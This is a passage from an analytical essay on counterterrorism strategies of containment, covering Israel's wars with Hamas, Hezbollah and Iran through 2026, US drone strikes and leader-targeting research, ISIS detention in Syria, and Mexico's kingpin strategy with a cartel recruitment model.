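The readiness failure best explains why so many people died that day, but not how Hamas came to have the force that attacked. Much of the blame for that lies with the policy of using money and occasional operations to maintain calm.

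### The attempt to destroy Hamas

Israel responded by declaring that it would destroy Hamas's military and governing capabilities and bring the hostages home. It had never before made elimination its official aim in Gaza. Byman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that Israel's goals conflicted and that it would have to choose between them. The clearest conflict concerned the hostages, because Hamas would release most of them only if Israel halted the war meant to destroy it. Negotiated deals eventually freed far more living hostages than military rescues.

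By the ceasefire of October 2025, the war had killed more than 67,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters. That is at least 16 times the toll of the four earlier operations combined. Israel had destroyed most of Hamas's rockets and killed most of its pre-war commanders. But in January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. By that estimate, even a war on this scale had not removed fighters much faster than Hamas could replace them, although the new recruits were less capable because they had less training and fewer weapons.

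Hamas survived as a working organisation. On 6 December 2026 Israel announced that it had killed Nafiz Sobahe, who had led Hamas's military wing since May, and two Hamas sources confirmed his death to AFP. Geo News' *Israeli military claims it killed chief of Hamas's armed wing in Gaza* (2026), carrying an AFP report, described him as the fifth person to die in that post since the war began. His predecessor had held the post for only days. Such losses must make planning difficult, but Hamas repeatedly filled the post.

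Hamas has not disarmed either. In the summer of 2026, Israel said it would not withdraw until Hamas gave up its weapons under a US-backed plan. In July, The Jerusalem Post reported a two-week truce meant to start the process. *Gaza strikes continue as questions remain over proposed ceasefire implementation* (Ben Kimon and Halabi, 2026) reported that strikes were continuing by early August and that Palestinian officials had reported 18 deaths. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Stalemate in Gaza* still described disarmament as stalled. Israel's cabinet then approved an international force whose sole mission, it said, would be to disarm Hamas. The force's American commander hoped to send in up to 500 troops over two months, a small number for a task the Israeli army had not finished in three years.

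The ceasefire left Israeli troops in control of just over half of Gaza, behind a boundary called the yellow line that they mark with concrete blocks. *Israel's yellow line, a shifting edge of war pushing Gazans from home* (al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj, 2026) found that the military zone was expanding. One resident of Gaza City said he was moving his family for the seventh or eighth time. The zone puts more distance between Hamas and Israeli villages, which would make another surprise attack much harder. It also crowds Gaza's population into less land and keeps Israeli soldiers where Hamas can attack them.

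### Lebanon and the new buffer zones

In Lebanon, Hezbollah began firing on Israel the day after the Hamas attack, and about 60,000 Israelis left their homes near the border. Israel responded with limited strikes for most of a year. In September 2024, it detonated explosives hidden in thousands of Hezbollah pagers, killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and bombed much of its arsenal. A ceasefire followed that November, but Israel continued to strike what it described as Hezbollah's attempts to rebuild.

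This was a clear change from the years after 2006, when Israel mostly watched Hezbollah's arsenal grow. But it did not produce a lasting peace, and in the spring of 2026 Israel and Hezbollah were fighting heavily again. Israeli troops held a "security zone" inside southern Lebanon, the name Israel had also used for the area it occupied there until 2000. On 4 June, hours after Israel and Lebanon agreed to implement a ceasefire, Israel bombed several places in the south and Hezbollah claimed attacks on Israeli troops, according to Naharnet's *Israel strikes south despite truce announcement* (2026).

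The pattern continued through the year. Prentis (2026) reported in *Israeli army strikes southern Lebanon in response to alleged ceasefire breach* that Israel struck in August after accusing Hezbollah of a breach, and that direct talks between Israel and Lebanon in Rome ended as a result. On 30 November, Israeli aircraft hit two more southern towns while drones flew over Beirut. Israeli planners can argue that frequent strikes prevent another arsenal like the one of 2023. But the strikes also make it less likely that the Lebanese government can keep talks going, and without talks Hezbollah is harder to disarm by agreement.

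Israel took a similar precaution in Syria. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Israeli troops moved into the UN-monitored buffer zone beyond the Golan Heights before any new threat had formed there.

### Periodic strikes on Iran

Israel and Iran had fought for decades mainly through sabotage, assassinations and Iran's allies. From April 2024 they attacked each other openly. Fox (2026) set out the sequence of attacks in *Five rounds with Iran in two years expose the gap*, written for the Israeli news site Ynet.

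| Round | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Iran launched drones and missiles, and Israel struck an air-defence system in reply | A second Iranian attack in under six months |
| October 2024 | Iran attacked again, and Israel hit air defences and 12 mixers for making missile fuel | Israeli officials estimated a one-year setback to missile production |
| June 2025 | Israel bombed nuclear and military sites for 12 days, and Iranian fire killed 33 people in Israel | Netanyahu declared a victory that would last for generations |
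| From 28 February 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked, seeking also to bring down the government | The government survived |
| June 2026 | Iran fired on Israel again, and a short exchange followed | Washington reached a memorandum of understanding with Tehran |

Fox points out that the achievements of June 2025 lasted about eight months. The intervals between attacks look like mowing, at a faster pace than in Gaza, but they reflect Israeli and American decisions as well as Iranian recovery. The February 2026 attack had a larger aim than the June 2025 attack, so it does not prove that Iran had rebuilt everything it lost.

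CSIS argued during the 2026 war that periodic strikes would not work against a state like Iran. It cited the threat to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the added incentive to build a nuclear weapon, Iran's population of more than 90 million and its 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran could also hit airports and energy plants in the Gulf, and it had adapted its tactics against shipping from the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had disrupted traffic in the Red Sea. Inbar and Shamir had themselves set Iran apart in 2013, writing that its nuclear ambitions required "separate treatment".

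The results so far partly support this. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, estimated that the attacks had delayed the nuclear programme by three to five years and devastated Iran's defence industries, but noted that the uranium remained. That delay is longer than the quiet produced by any operation in Gaza, and a defender who only wanted time might call it a success. But while Israel could survive misjudging Hamas's rocket stocks by half, a similar mistake about enriched uranium might mean that it attacked too late to prevent a nuclear-armed Iran.

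The strikes also depended on the United States. Bergman (2026), in *Iran Had the Last Word*, a Hebrew analysis of the June fighting, concluded that Israel had failed to draw President Trump back into the war and had exposed how much it relied on him. CSIS had noted Trump's talk of returning for "spot hits" when needed. A strategy of repeated strikes needs American willingness to return to last through many presidencies, and here it weakened within months. Ezra Taylor's comment in The Jerusalem Post, *How Israel's 'mowing the grass' strategy brought us here*, blamed Israel for fighting Iran as "another lawn to mow" instead of building a coalition of the many countries Iran had harmed. It is doubtful that those countries would have joined, since several had opposed Iran for decades without wanting a war.

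### Whether the old strategy has returned

In several respects Israel is doing what it did before 2023, but with more force. It strikes Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran, they partly recover, and it strikes again. It has no agreed plan for who should govern Gaza. Officials still speak of destroying Hamas, but three years of war have only weakened it.

The argument against this comparison is that Israel now uses force differently. Instead of carrying out short, occasional operations, it holds land in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria and attacks its enemies when they show early signs of recovery. It no longer pays for calm or treats Hamas as a useful government. This approach looks more like Israel's policy in the West Bank after 2002 than its policy in Gaza before 2023. In the growth model, Israel has moved from occasionally cutting its enemies' strength to steadily removing it, which should keep them weaker.

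Both descriptions are partly right. Israel has changed its methods a great deal and its declared aim completely, but it is still managing enemies it has failed to eliminate. Managing them continuously also leads to more deaths between wars. Palestinian authorities counted more than 1,700 deaths in Gaza in the 14 months after the October 2025 ceasefire, roughly half the combined toll of the four large operations from 2008 to 2021. Seven Israeli soldiers and one contractor died there in the same period.

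A change of government may not change Israel's strategy much. In November 2026, 67 of the 120 members of parliament backed Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, to replace Netanyahu. Eisenkot promised to keep attacking Hamas's capabilities. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026* found that the two men largely agreed on Iran and that neither had a clear plan for Gaza.

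## Al-Qaeda and ISIS after the loss of territory

The United States has managed its jihadist enemies from much farther away than Israel has managed its own. Al-Qaeda lost its bases in Afghanistan in late 2001, and its leaders moved into Pakistan's tribal areas. ISIS, which at its height governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria, lost its last Syrian village in March 2019. Both groups survived underground, and American forces pursued them with aircraft, small ground units and local partners. The stated goal against ISIS was its "enduring defeat", but in practice the campaign became an effort to keep the group weak.

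### Drone strikes in Pakistan

From 2004 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, almost all in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a mountainous region of about three million people where the Pakistani state had little presence. The strikes mainly targeted al-Qaeda, the Pakistan Taliban and the Haqqani network, an Afghan insurgent group. They were rare until 2008 and peaked at about 120 in 2010.

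Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared 1,729 district-weeks across the region's seven districts from 2007 to 2011. They argued that the week of a strike depends largely on chance factors such as cloud cover, the availability of an armed drone, and the work schedules of the officials who must approve it. After adjusting for lasting differences between districts and for region-wide changes over time, they estimated that a district had 0.68 terrorist attacks in a week with a strike, nearly a quarter below the average of 0.88. They found no firm evidence that the effect outlasted the week, so the militants may only have been lying low.

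Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied the programme as a whole instead of single strikes, comparing areas where American drones could fly with areas where they could not. They associated the programme with nine to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month, in an area that had about 21 a month the year before. The strikes did too little damage to account for this drop, and Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear. If militants are afraid of drones every week, weeks without a strike are also quieter than they would otherwise be, and Johnston and Sarbahi's method does not capture that part of the effect.

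According to Mir's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, fighters who feared drone strikes cut back on travel and communication, suspected each other of spying, and deserted. In a letter that US forces later captured, Osama bin Laden advised his followers not to leave their safe houses on clear days. The drones took years to have this effect. Mir's article *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* found that both al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban expanded between 2004 and 2007, and declined only after 2008, when the United States had enough surveillance to find its targets and could act on leads before they went out of date. Pakistani intelligence secretly helped. Mir found that the United States struggled in Yemen, where it had less surveillance, acted on leads more slowly, and got less local help.

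Mahmood and Jetter (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Gone with the wind*. They compared windy with calm days, because drones fly less in strong winds. If wind has no other influence on terrorism, this comparison shows what the strikes cause. They concluded that the 420 strikes from 2006 to 2016 caused up to 19 percent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan and more than 3,000 deaths, or about seven for each strike. An earlier version, *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (2019), reports that a conventional regression found no relationship, so the result depends heavily on the wind comparison. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues reproduced the findings in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*. Their replication largely rules out a computing error, but it cannot prove that wind affects terrorism only through drones.

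Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, compared strikes that killed a terrorist leader with strikes that targeted one and missed. In three of the six months after a hit, the leader's group carried out 48 to 70 percent more attacks than after a miss. Rigterink argues that a new leader has less control over operatives, who often want more violence than their leaders do. Consistent with this, attacks on civilians and attacks that the group did not claim rose markedly.

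Much of the disagreement comes from where each study measured violence. Johnston and Sarbahi counted violence in and around the tribal areas, as did Mir and Moore. Mahmood and Jetter counted attacks across Pakistan, and Rigterink counted a group's attacks anywhere. Gartzke and Walsh argue in *The drawbacks of drones* that the strikes pushed militants to move their operations to cities. Johnston and Sarbahi found no such displacement within 150 kilometres, but Karachi is several times that distance away. The strikes could have reduced violence in Waziristan while increasing it in Pakistan's cities. Rigterink's result is also compatible with a useful campaign, because it compares one kind of drone strike with another, not with no strikes.

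None of these studies measures attacks on the United States, which were the main reason for the campaign but too rare to analyse this way. Mir thinks the strikes did enough damage to disrupt such plots. The strikes also killed civilians. Rigterink cites one estimate that civilians made up 32 percent of the dead between 2004 and 2010, along with several reasons to doubt any such figure. Mir found little sign that these deaths helped the groups recruit locally, and concluded that the case to the US government for protecting civilians would have to rest on moral grounds alone.

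### Removing leaders

Leadership targeting means killing or capturing the heads of a group. Political scientists reached different conclusions about it in three well-known studies. Jenna Jordan called it ineffective in 2009, in research summarised in Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010). Bryan Price defended it in 2012 and set out his findings in the Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*. Patrick Johnston found in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) that it helped governments.

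| Study | Cases | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 298 removals in 96 groups, 1945–2004 | Targeted and untargeted groups | 17 percent of removals led to the group's collapse |
| Price | 204 removals among 207 groups, 1970–2008 | Groups that had and had not lost a leader | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns against insurgents, 1975–2003 | Successful and failed attempts | Success raised the chance of government victory that year by about 32 percentage points |

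Jordan's 17 percent success rate is less discouraging than it sounds, because it amounts to about 51 successes, so as many as half of the 96 targeted groups may eventually have collapsed. The finding that 70 percent of untargeted groups collapsed is more damaging to the case for targeting leaders. But governments are more likely to hunt the leaders of strong, dangerous groups, which would outlast weak ones anyway. Johnston largely avoids this problem by comparing successful and failed attempts to remove leaders, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds.

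Price's ratios are also relative to a group's baseline chance of ending. If a group has a 5 percent chance of ending in a given year, the ratios imply a chance of roughly 17 to 29 percent after it loses its leader. That is a large increase, but the group would still probably survive the year.

The researchers also meant different things by success. Jordan counted a leader's removal as successful only if the group was then inactive for two years, as the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* explains. That is a fair test for a government that wants to eliminate a group, but it is too strict for one that only wants to weaken it, because a removal that halves the group's strength still counts as a failure. Jordan also looked at weakening in three cases, and found that removing leaders made little difference to the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, while Hamas and the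 Basque group ETA carried out more attacks or deadlier ones.

Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, raised fair objections to Price's and Johnston's studies. Only about 30 percent of the groups Price studied ended within two years of losing a leader, and when a group ends a decade later, something else may have ended it. Johnston studied insurgencies, which need not attack civilians, and considered only top leaders. His data also end in 2003, before many of the cases in which a group survived the removal of its leader. Groups whose leaders escaped a failed attempt to remove them may also have lost leaders at other times.

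Jordan and Price agree most closely on age. In Jordan's data, almost a third of groups under ten years old dissolved after losing a leader, and no group aged 40 or more did. Price found that a group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end, that the effect halved after ten years, and that it might vanish after about 20. They disagree on size, perhaps because Price excluded groups with fewer than four attacks, which left out many of the tiny groups Jordan found most fragile. They also disagree on religion. Jordan found that fewer than 5 percent of religious groups fell apart after losing a leader, while Price found that religious groups were almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after such a loss.

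Al-Qaeda was more than 20 years old when American commandos killed bin Laden in 2011, and it survived him. ISIS lost four overall leaders between 2019 and 2023, and its attacks in Syria then rose sharply. Jordan attributes such resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology in a 2019 book that, according to *No Silver Bullets*, covers more than 1,000 removals of leaders in 180 groups. Price thought removing leaders was more likely to break terrorist groups than drug cartels, where profit attracts a steady supply of successors. For an old group with a working bureaucracy, though, removing a leader is better understood as another way to weaken the group than as a way to end it.

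### Guarding the remains of ISIS

After ISIS lost its last territory in 2019, the United States kept a small force in Syria, numbering about 900 troops for several years, and a larger one in Iraq. Its main partner in Syria was the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led militia that had done most of the ground fighting and now governed the mostly Arab north-east. The SDF raided ISIS cells with American intelligence and air support.

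The SDF also had to hold captured fighters and their families. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Al-Hol's Collapse* describes a network of 27 prisons and camps that held about 40,000 people, roughly 9,000 of them in formal detention. American commanders called the captured fighters an "ISIS army in detention". Al-Hol, the largest camp, held more than 70,000 people in 2019 and about 25,000 by January 2026, mostly women and children. Some residents enforced ISIS's rules inside the camp, while many others had no connection to the group. Foreign governments were slow to take their citizens back, so an arrangement meant to be temporary lasted seven years.

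Detention contained captured ISIS fighters only while the guards stayed at their posts. In January 2022, ISIS fighters attacked a prison in the Syrian city of Hasakah to free its inmates, and the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) needed about ten days and American air strikes to regain control.

ISIS also recovered outside the camps. Lister (2026), in *The Collapse of ISIS in Syria*, reports that ISIS attacks in Syria tripled in 2024 and deaths from them doubled. ISIS had a refuge in the central desert, where Bashar al-Assad's government nominally ruled but paid the group little attention. Assad fell on 8 December 2024, and within hours American aircraft hit more than 75 ISIS targets in that desert. The new government was led by Sunni Islamists who had fought ISIS, so the group could no longer claim to be defending Sunnis against Assad. Attacks fell by nearly half in 2025.

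### The events of 2026

In January 2026 the Syrian government attacked the SDF and captured most of the north-east within days. SDF guards left for the front, sometimes before government troops had arrived to replace them. At least 150 ISIS detainees escaped from a prison at Shaddadi. American soldiers secured the Hasakah prison that ISIS had attacked in 2022, and the US military moved 5,704 detainees to Iraq. The al-Hol camp had no security force for a time, and as many as 20,000 people left with no record of where they went. The government closed the camp on 22 February. In mid-April the last American base in Syria closed, ending a ten-year presence, according to the *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026), the official audit of the campaign.

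That audit appeared in May. Kurdistan24's *U.S. Oversight Report Warns of Looming ISIS Resurgence* reports that American intelligence officials thought ISIS would probably try to rebuild its networks with help from people who had escaped or left detention. Several dozen of the Shaddadi escapees were still free. The departure of US troops had also made it harder to vet possible Syrian partners, and future cooperation was in "limbo".

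Lister's article, published on 8 June, described ISIS as close to collapse. Lister counts every violent incident in Syria that at least two reputable sources confirm. ISIS averaged 29 attacks a month in 2025. In May 2026 it carried out eight, which killed four people. Both were the lowest monthly figures since the group emerged in Syria in 2013. The other values in the table are approximate, calculated from the percentage changes Lister gives.

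| Period | ISIS attacks a month in Syria | Who held the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Just under 20 | Assad in the centre, the SDF and US troops in the north-east |
| 2024 | Just under 60 | The same until December |
| 2025 | 29 | The new government in the centre, the SDF and US troops in the north-east |
| January to April 2026 | About 24 | The government in most of the country, US troops leaving |
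| May 2026 | 8 | The government in most of the country, no US bases |

The audit covers January to March, before the steepest fall, and its warning concerns what ISIS might become able to do, while Lister counts what it did, so the two do not directly contradict each other. *Al-Hol's Collapse* argues that ISIS had good reason to keep quiet in 2026, because large attacks would bring a military response, while recruiting and moving people through a disordered country carried little risk. The head of Iraqi intelligence claimed that the number of ISIS fighters had grown fivefold in a year, but Syrian intelligence officers told Lister that only scattered individuals remained, with no organisation. Both governments had reasons to favour their own accounts, since Iraq had an interest in keeping foreign help and Syria in showing that it could manage alone.

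Time should show which of these possibilities is correct, since a group that is rebuilding eventually attacks, but Lister's figures end less than two months after the last base closed, and later events are only indirect evidence. On 24 June, Army Times' *Airstrike killed senior ISIS commander in Syria, CENTCOM says* (2026) reported that American aircraft were still killing ISIS leaders in Syria. On 30 September the Pentagon ended its operation in Iraq as well, declaring ISIS defeated "as an organized military threat", according to CBS News' *U.S. military declares end of anti-ISIS Operation Inherent Resolve in Iraq* (2026). Rose and Chernov Hwang (2026), in *US withdrawal won't end the region's ISIS dilemma*, replied that Iraq, Syria and their neighbours would have to cooperate to replace what American troops had provided.

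### Whether the Kurdish partnership had begun to help ISIS

Lister also makes the stronger claim that the American presence and the SDF became "counterproductive" at some point after 2019. Many Arabs resented SDF rule and blamed the United States for sustaining it, and ISIS recruited among them. In 2025, 90 percent of its attacks took place in SDF-held areas. ISIS had less resentment to exploit once the SDF had lost and the Americans had gone.

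This is doubtful for the years before 2025, since the partnership was much the same in 2023 and 2024 but attacks tripled. The desert refuge probably explains part of the increase. It lay outside SDF territory and, until Assad fell, was largely out of reach of American aircraft. The largest drop, of nearly 30 attacks a month, came in 2025 while the partnership was still in place. Lister himself calls the end of Assad's rule the "true catastrophic loss" for ISIS.

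For 2026 the claim is more plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from other causes. Attacks fell by only 17 percent in the months after the SDF's defeat, then by another 67 percent after American troops left. If resentment of Kurdish rule was the main cause, the early drop would probably have been larger, unless local networks took months to fall apart. Other events around the same time could also explain the decline. Over two weeks around the new year, Syrian forces used informers they had placed in ISIS cells to capture the group's overall commander in the country and its commanders for Damascus and the south. The United States had carried out a large round of air strikes in December. The transfers to Iraq removed thousands of experienced fighters whom ISIS might have freed. ISIS also lost familiar targets when SDF patrols and checkpoints disappeared, and the new authorities may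 have reported small attacks less consistently.

Working with the SDF while a second force hunted the same enemy had drawbacks. In October 2025, American soldiers on a raid shot and killed Khaled al-Masoud without knowing that he was one of the Syrian interior minister's most valuable agents inside ISIS. Closer cooperation with Damascus might have saved him. But the SDF was also guarding thousands of prisoners, and its sudden defeat allowed the escapes and the emptying of al-Hol. By 2025 the partnership seems to have become a poor way to police Arab towns, but the evidence does not show that Syria would have been safer if the United States had abandoned the partnership in 2019.

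Lister's explanation is mainly about recruitment, which the growth model represents by r. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a fall in r from 0.5 to 0.4 shrinks the group from 4,000 members to 2,500 with no extra arrests or strikes. To get the same result by force, the defender would have to raise the pressure by a quarter and keep it there. The change of government in Damascus may have weakened ISIS more than years of raids did, though American planners could not have counted on it.

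The fall in attacks is weak evidence for ending pressure altogether, because the pressure continued after American troops left. Syrian forces took over the raids, and intelligence from the United States and other countries helped them foil ten large plots.

### Africa and Afghanistan

As ISIS shrank in Syria and Iraq, its branches elsewhere became more important. *Al-Hol's Collapse* describes a recent audio message in which ISIS still treated the two countries as its symbolic centre but made Africa and attacks by individual sympathisers its current focus. The UN Security Council's monitoring team reported in July 2025 that al-Qaeda, ISIS and their affiliates were most active in parts of Africa, and attributed their shift there partly to ISIS's losses in the Middle East.

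The threat does not seem to have simply moved from Iraq and Syria to other regions, because groups elsewhere were already active while ISIS still held Mosul and Raqqa. ISIS's Afghan branch formed in January 2015, and Boko Haram in Nigeria pledged allegiance to ISIS that March. Al-Qaeda's allies in Mali had been fighting there since 2012. All of these groups grew out of local wars and recruited mostly local men. Pressure also fell in parts of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, as French troops left Mali in 2022 and American troops left Niger in 2024. Weak governments and departing foreign armies would probably have helped these groups even if ISIS had kept its territory. ISIS's defeat seems to have moved only money, propaganda and the attention of its leaders.

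Displacement is more plausible in Afghanistan. When the Taliban took power in 2021, they released prisoners who included members of ISIS's Afghan branch, then spent years hunting the group. Its attacks inside Afghanistan declined, but in 2024 it killed more than 90 people in the Iranian city of Kerman and more than 140 at a concert hall near Moscow. The group may have turned to attacks abroad because the Taliban made it harder to operate at home, or because Central Asian recruits gave it a new opportunity to do so. The UN team estimated that it had only about 2,000 fighters.

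These cases resemble the evidence from Pakistan, where counts limited to the tribal areas made the drones look more successful than counts across the whole country did. A government that judges its campaign by attacks in one place will tend to overrate its success. Displacement can still leave people safer overall if the group loses skilled members or money in the move. Measuring that would require consistent counts across every country where the group operates, but in much of the Sahel few journalists or officials are left to record attacks.

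## Removing cartel leaders in Mexico

American agents were hunting the heads of drug cartels long before the drone campaign against al-Qaeda. Targeting cartel leaders is called the kingpin strategy. In an official history, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2026) dates the strategy to 1992, when its main targets were the Medellín and Cali cartels of Colombia.

Robert Bonner, who ran the DEA at the time, later complained that people misunderstood the name "kingpin strategy". In a 2012 lecture, transcribed in the agency's *The Kingpin Strategy* (2021), he said agents were supposed to attack a cartel's supply chains, production, distribution, finances, assets and communications all at once. He expected this to make the kingpin and his possible successors easier to catch, after which the organisation would collapse. Bonner believed only a handful of lieutenants had the skill to take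 over, while couriers and gunmen were easy to replace.

His example was José Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha, a leader of the Medellín cartel. Colombian police dug up his financial records on a ranch, and foreign governments froze more than $200 million in his accounts. Rodríguez Gacha ran out of cash and had to contact people to arrange a drug deal. Police learned where he was and killed him in 1989, before the strategy had a name.

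Bonner wanted to eliminate cartels. In Mexico, officials hoped the strategy would break national cartels, which could corrupt or intimidate a government, into smaller groups that local police could handle. This more modest aim was closer to managing the threat, since drug trafficking would continue but no longer endanger the state.

### Mexico's campaign since 2006

For much of the late twentieth century, Mexican officials managed traffickers by tolerating them. Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, describe unwritten agreements under which traffickers respected each other's territories and did not sell drugs in Mexico, while prosecutors and judges ignored their crimes. These agreements weakened in the 1990s, as the Guadalajara cartel split into four cartels and the party that had governed Mexico for decades lost power.

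In December 2006 the new president, Felipe Calderón, sent more than 5,000 soldiers and federal police to the state of Michoacán. The campaign involved about 45,000 troops by 2011. The government published a list of its 37 most wanted traffickers in March 2009 and had captured or killed 20 of them by January 2011.

The national homicide rate was steady before the campaign and stayed near the same level at first. It began to climb in January 2008, the month soldiers captured Alfredo Beltrán Leyva, the first cartel leader the campaign removed. His brothers blamed their partners in the Sinaloa cartel for the arrest and went to war with them. The homicide rate rose from about eight per 100,000 people in 2007 to 23 in 2011.

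### Homicides after a leader falls

*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Gabriela Calderón et al., 2015) describes four ways that removing a leader can increase violence. Members may fight over the succession, and rival cartels may attack while the group is weak. Local cells may turn to extortion and kidnapping once nobody controls them, because these crimes take less coordination than shipping drugs abroad. The cartel may also attack the state to discourage further arrests.

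The researchers studied the capture or killing of 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants between December 2006 and December 2010. They compared each municipality where one was captured or killed with a combination of other municipalities that had a similar earlier record of homicides. In the six months after a leader was captured or killed, homicides of men aged 15 to 39, which the researchers used as a proxy for cartel killings, were 36.5 percent higher than in the comparison, and other homicides were 34 percent higher. The estimates for the next six months were still positive but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

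Lindo and Padilla-Romo studied the first capture of a leader or regional lieutenant from each of five cartels, all in 2007 and 2008. They compared changes in homicide between municipalities where these cartels operated and those where they did not. In the municipality of the capture, the homicide rate rose by about 80 percent and stayed high for at least a year. It also rose by nearly 30 percent for six months in neighbouring municipalities where the same cartel operated, and eventually by 18 percent in more distant ones. They attributed about 11,600 deaths to these captures, enough to explain roughly a quarter of the rise in Mexico's homicide rate between 2006 and 2010.

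The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. One capture often leads to others, and Lindo and Padilla-Romo deliberately included the effects of whatever followed the first, while Calderón and colleagues estimated the effect of an average removal. The 80 percent figure also rests on only five captures, so it is a poor guide to the effect of the next one.

Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found that violence fell briefly and then rose for longer. The fall occurred only when the leaders were mid-level and the government arrested them instead of killing them. The mid-level condition makes this easier to reconcile with the other results, since Calderón and colleagues found no clear local increase in violence after the loss of a lieutenant. García-Ponce (2026), in *El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox*, suggests that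 an imprisoned leader may keep enough influence to hold off a fight over the succession.

Most of the evidence that removing leaders has no effect comes from particular results within these studies. Calderón and colleagues found no general increase in cartel killings in neighbouring municipalities, although the government's count of these killings rose in neighbouring municipalities with ports, airports or border crossings. Lindo and Padilla-Romo found no consistent link between major military operations and homicide, which suggests that the loss of leaders mattered more than the arrival of troops. According to a research overview by the Mexico Violence Resource Project, further splits may not increase violence once criminal groups have fragmented past a certain point.

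### Did the captures cause the violence?

Governments are more likely to catch a kingpin when his cartel is already in conflict. A cartel that is splitting has more members willing to inform on its leader, and fighting between cartels attracts troops. Alejandro Poiré, then the Mexican government's security spokesman, and his co-author María Teresa Martínez argued in 2011 that the state tended to intervene where turf wars had already begun.

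Suppose a hidden split in a cartel is about to raise killings in a town from 10 to 13 a month whatever the police do. Just before the fighting starts, the weaker faction betrays the leader to the police, who capture him. A researcher who compared the town with others that had the same record of killings up to that point would wrongly attribute all three extra deaths a month to the capture.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo found no unusual rise in homicide before the captures. They also found no change afterwards in domestic violence or infant mortality, which might have risen if these places had been deteriorating for other reasons. This eases the concern that visible turf wars were already under way, but a split inside a cartel may not affect homicide figures until it leads to open violence. A stronger test would compare successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, as Johnston did for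 insurgencies, but Calderón and colleagues had no data on failed attempts.

The Sinaloa cartel's recent war shows how hard it is to separate the effects of removing a leader from the conflicts that led to his removal. Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada had led the cartel for decades alongside Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. In July 2024, by Zambada's account, one of Guzmán's sons abducted him and flew him to the United States, where agents arrested them both. Within weeks, Zambada's followers, the Mayiza, were at war with the Chapitos, the faction led by Guzmán's sons. The fighting killed well over a thousand people in its first year. Zambada's arrest helped start the war, but the arrest itself happened because the two families had already fallen out.

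The published estimates therefore probably overstate the harm that captures do. Selection is unlikely to explain all of the estimated harm, because homicides rose soon after removals at different times and in different parts of the country. The evidence that removing top leaders made Mexico safer is much weaker than the evidence that it increased violence.

### From a few cartels to hundreds of groups

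Jane Esberg, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, used blogs that report on the drug war to count the armed groups operating in Mexico. The number rose from 76 in 2009 to 205 in 2020. After a criminal organisation lost its leader, an average of one additional group began operating in its territory. Esberg cautioned that this pattern partly reflects selection, because groups that are already weakening are more likely to lose their leaders.

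The strategy did fragment organized crime. In 2010, powerful groups such as the Sinaloa cartel had no competitor in 47 percent of the areas where they operated. By 2020, that share had fallen to 29 percent. After Mexico extradited El Chapo to the United States in 2017, two Sinaloa factions fought over the border state of Sonora, and two other cartels moved in. The state's homicide rate roughly doubled in four years.

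But local police could not handle the smaller groups. Almost 90 percent of violent crimes in Mexico went unpunished, according to Esberg, and some officials worked with the criminals. Many of the new groups fought over fuel, avocados and other local business, which brought the violence closer to ordinary people. The policy failed by the standard of harm reduction, since Mexico had more than 30,000 homicides every year from 2017.

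Mexico did not get rid of national cartels either. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* (2026) reports that the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) formed in 2010 after security forces killed a Sinaloa leader. The CJNG bought military-grade weapons, shot down an army helicopter in 2015 and became one of the most powerful cartels in the country.

### A model of cartel recruitment

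Cartels also lose thousands of ordinary members every year, yet they have kept growing. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, a paper published in *Science*, built a model to explain how. For each of 150 cartels, they wrote

dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − η(Cᵢ/C) − θ Σ CᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ − ωCᵢ²

Here Cᵢ is the number of members in cartel i, C is the total across all cartels, and time runs in weeks. The four terms work as follows:

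- **Recruitment.** Each member brings in ρ new ones a week, about 2.5 for every thousand members.
- **Arrests.** The state removes a fixed number of people, η, about 110 a week, and each cartel's share depends on its size.
- **Deaths.** Losses in fighting depend on the sizes of both cartels and on Sᵢⱼ, which is higher when they clash in more states and lower when cartel i has more allies.
- **Saturation.** Large cartels lose some members to internal disputes and dropouts, at a very small rate ω.

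No one has a list of cartel members, so Prieto-Curiel and colleagues inferred the cartels' size from their losses. They assumed that cartel members made up 10 percent of Mexico's murdered and missing people and 5 percent of those sent to prison. They estimated that the cartels grew from 115,000 members in 2012 to 175,000 in 2022. In 2021, by their estimate, the cartels recruited 19,300 people and lost 6,500 in fighting and 5,700 to arrest, a net gain of about 7,100.

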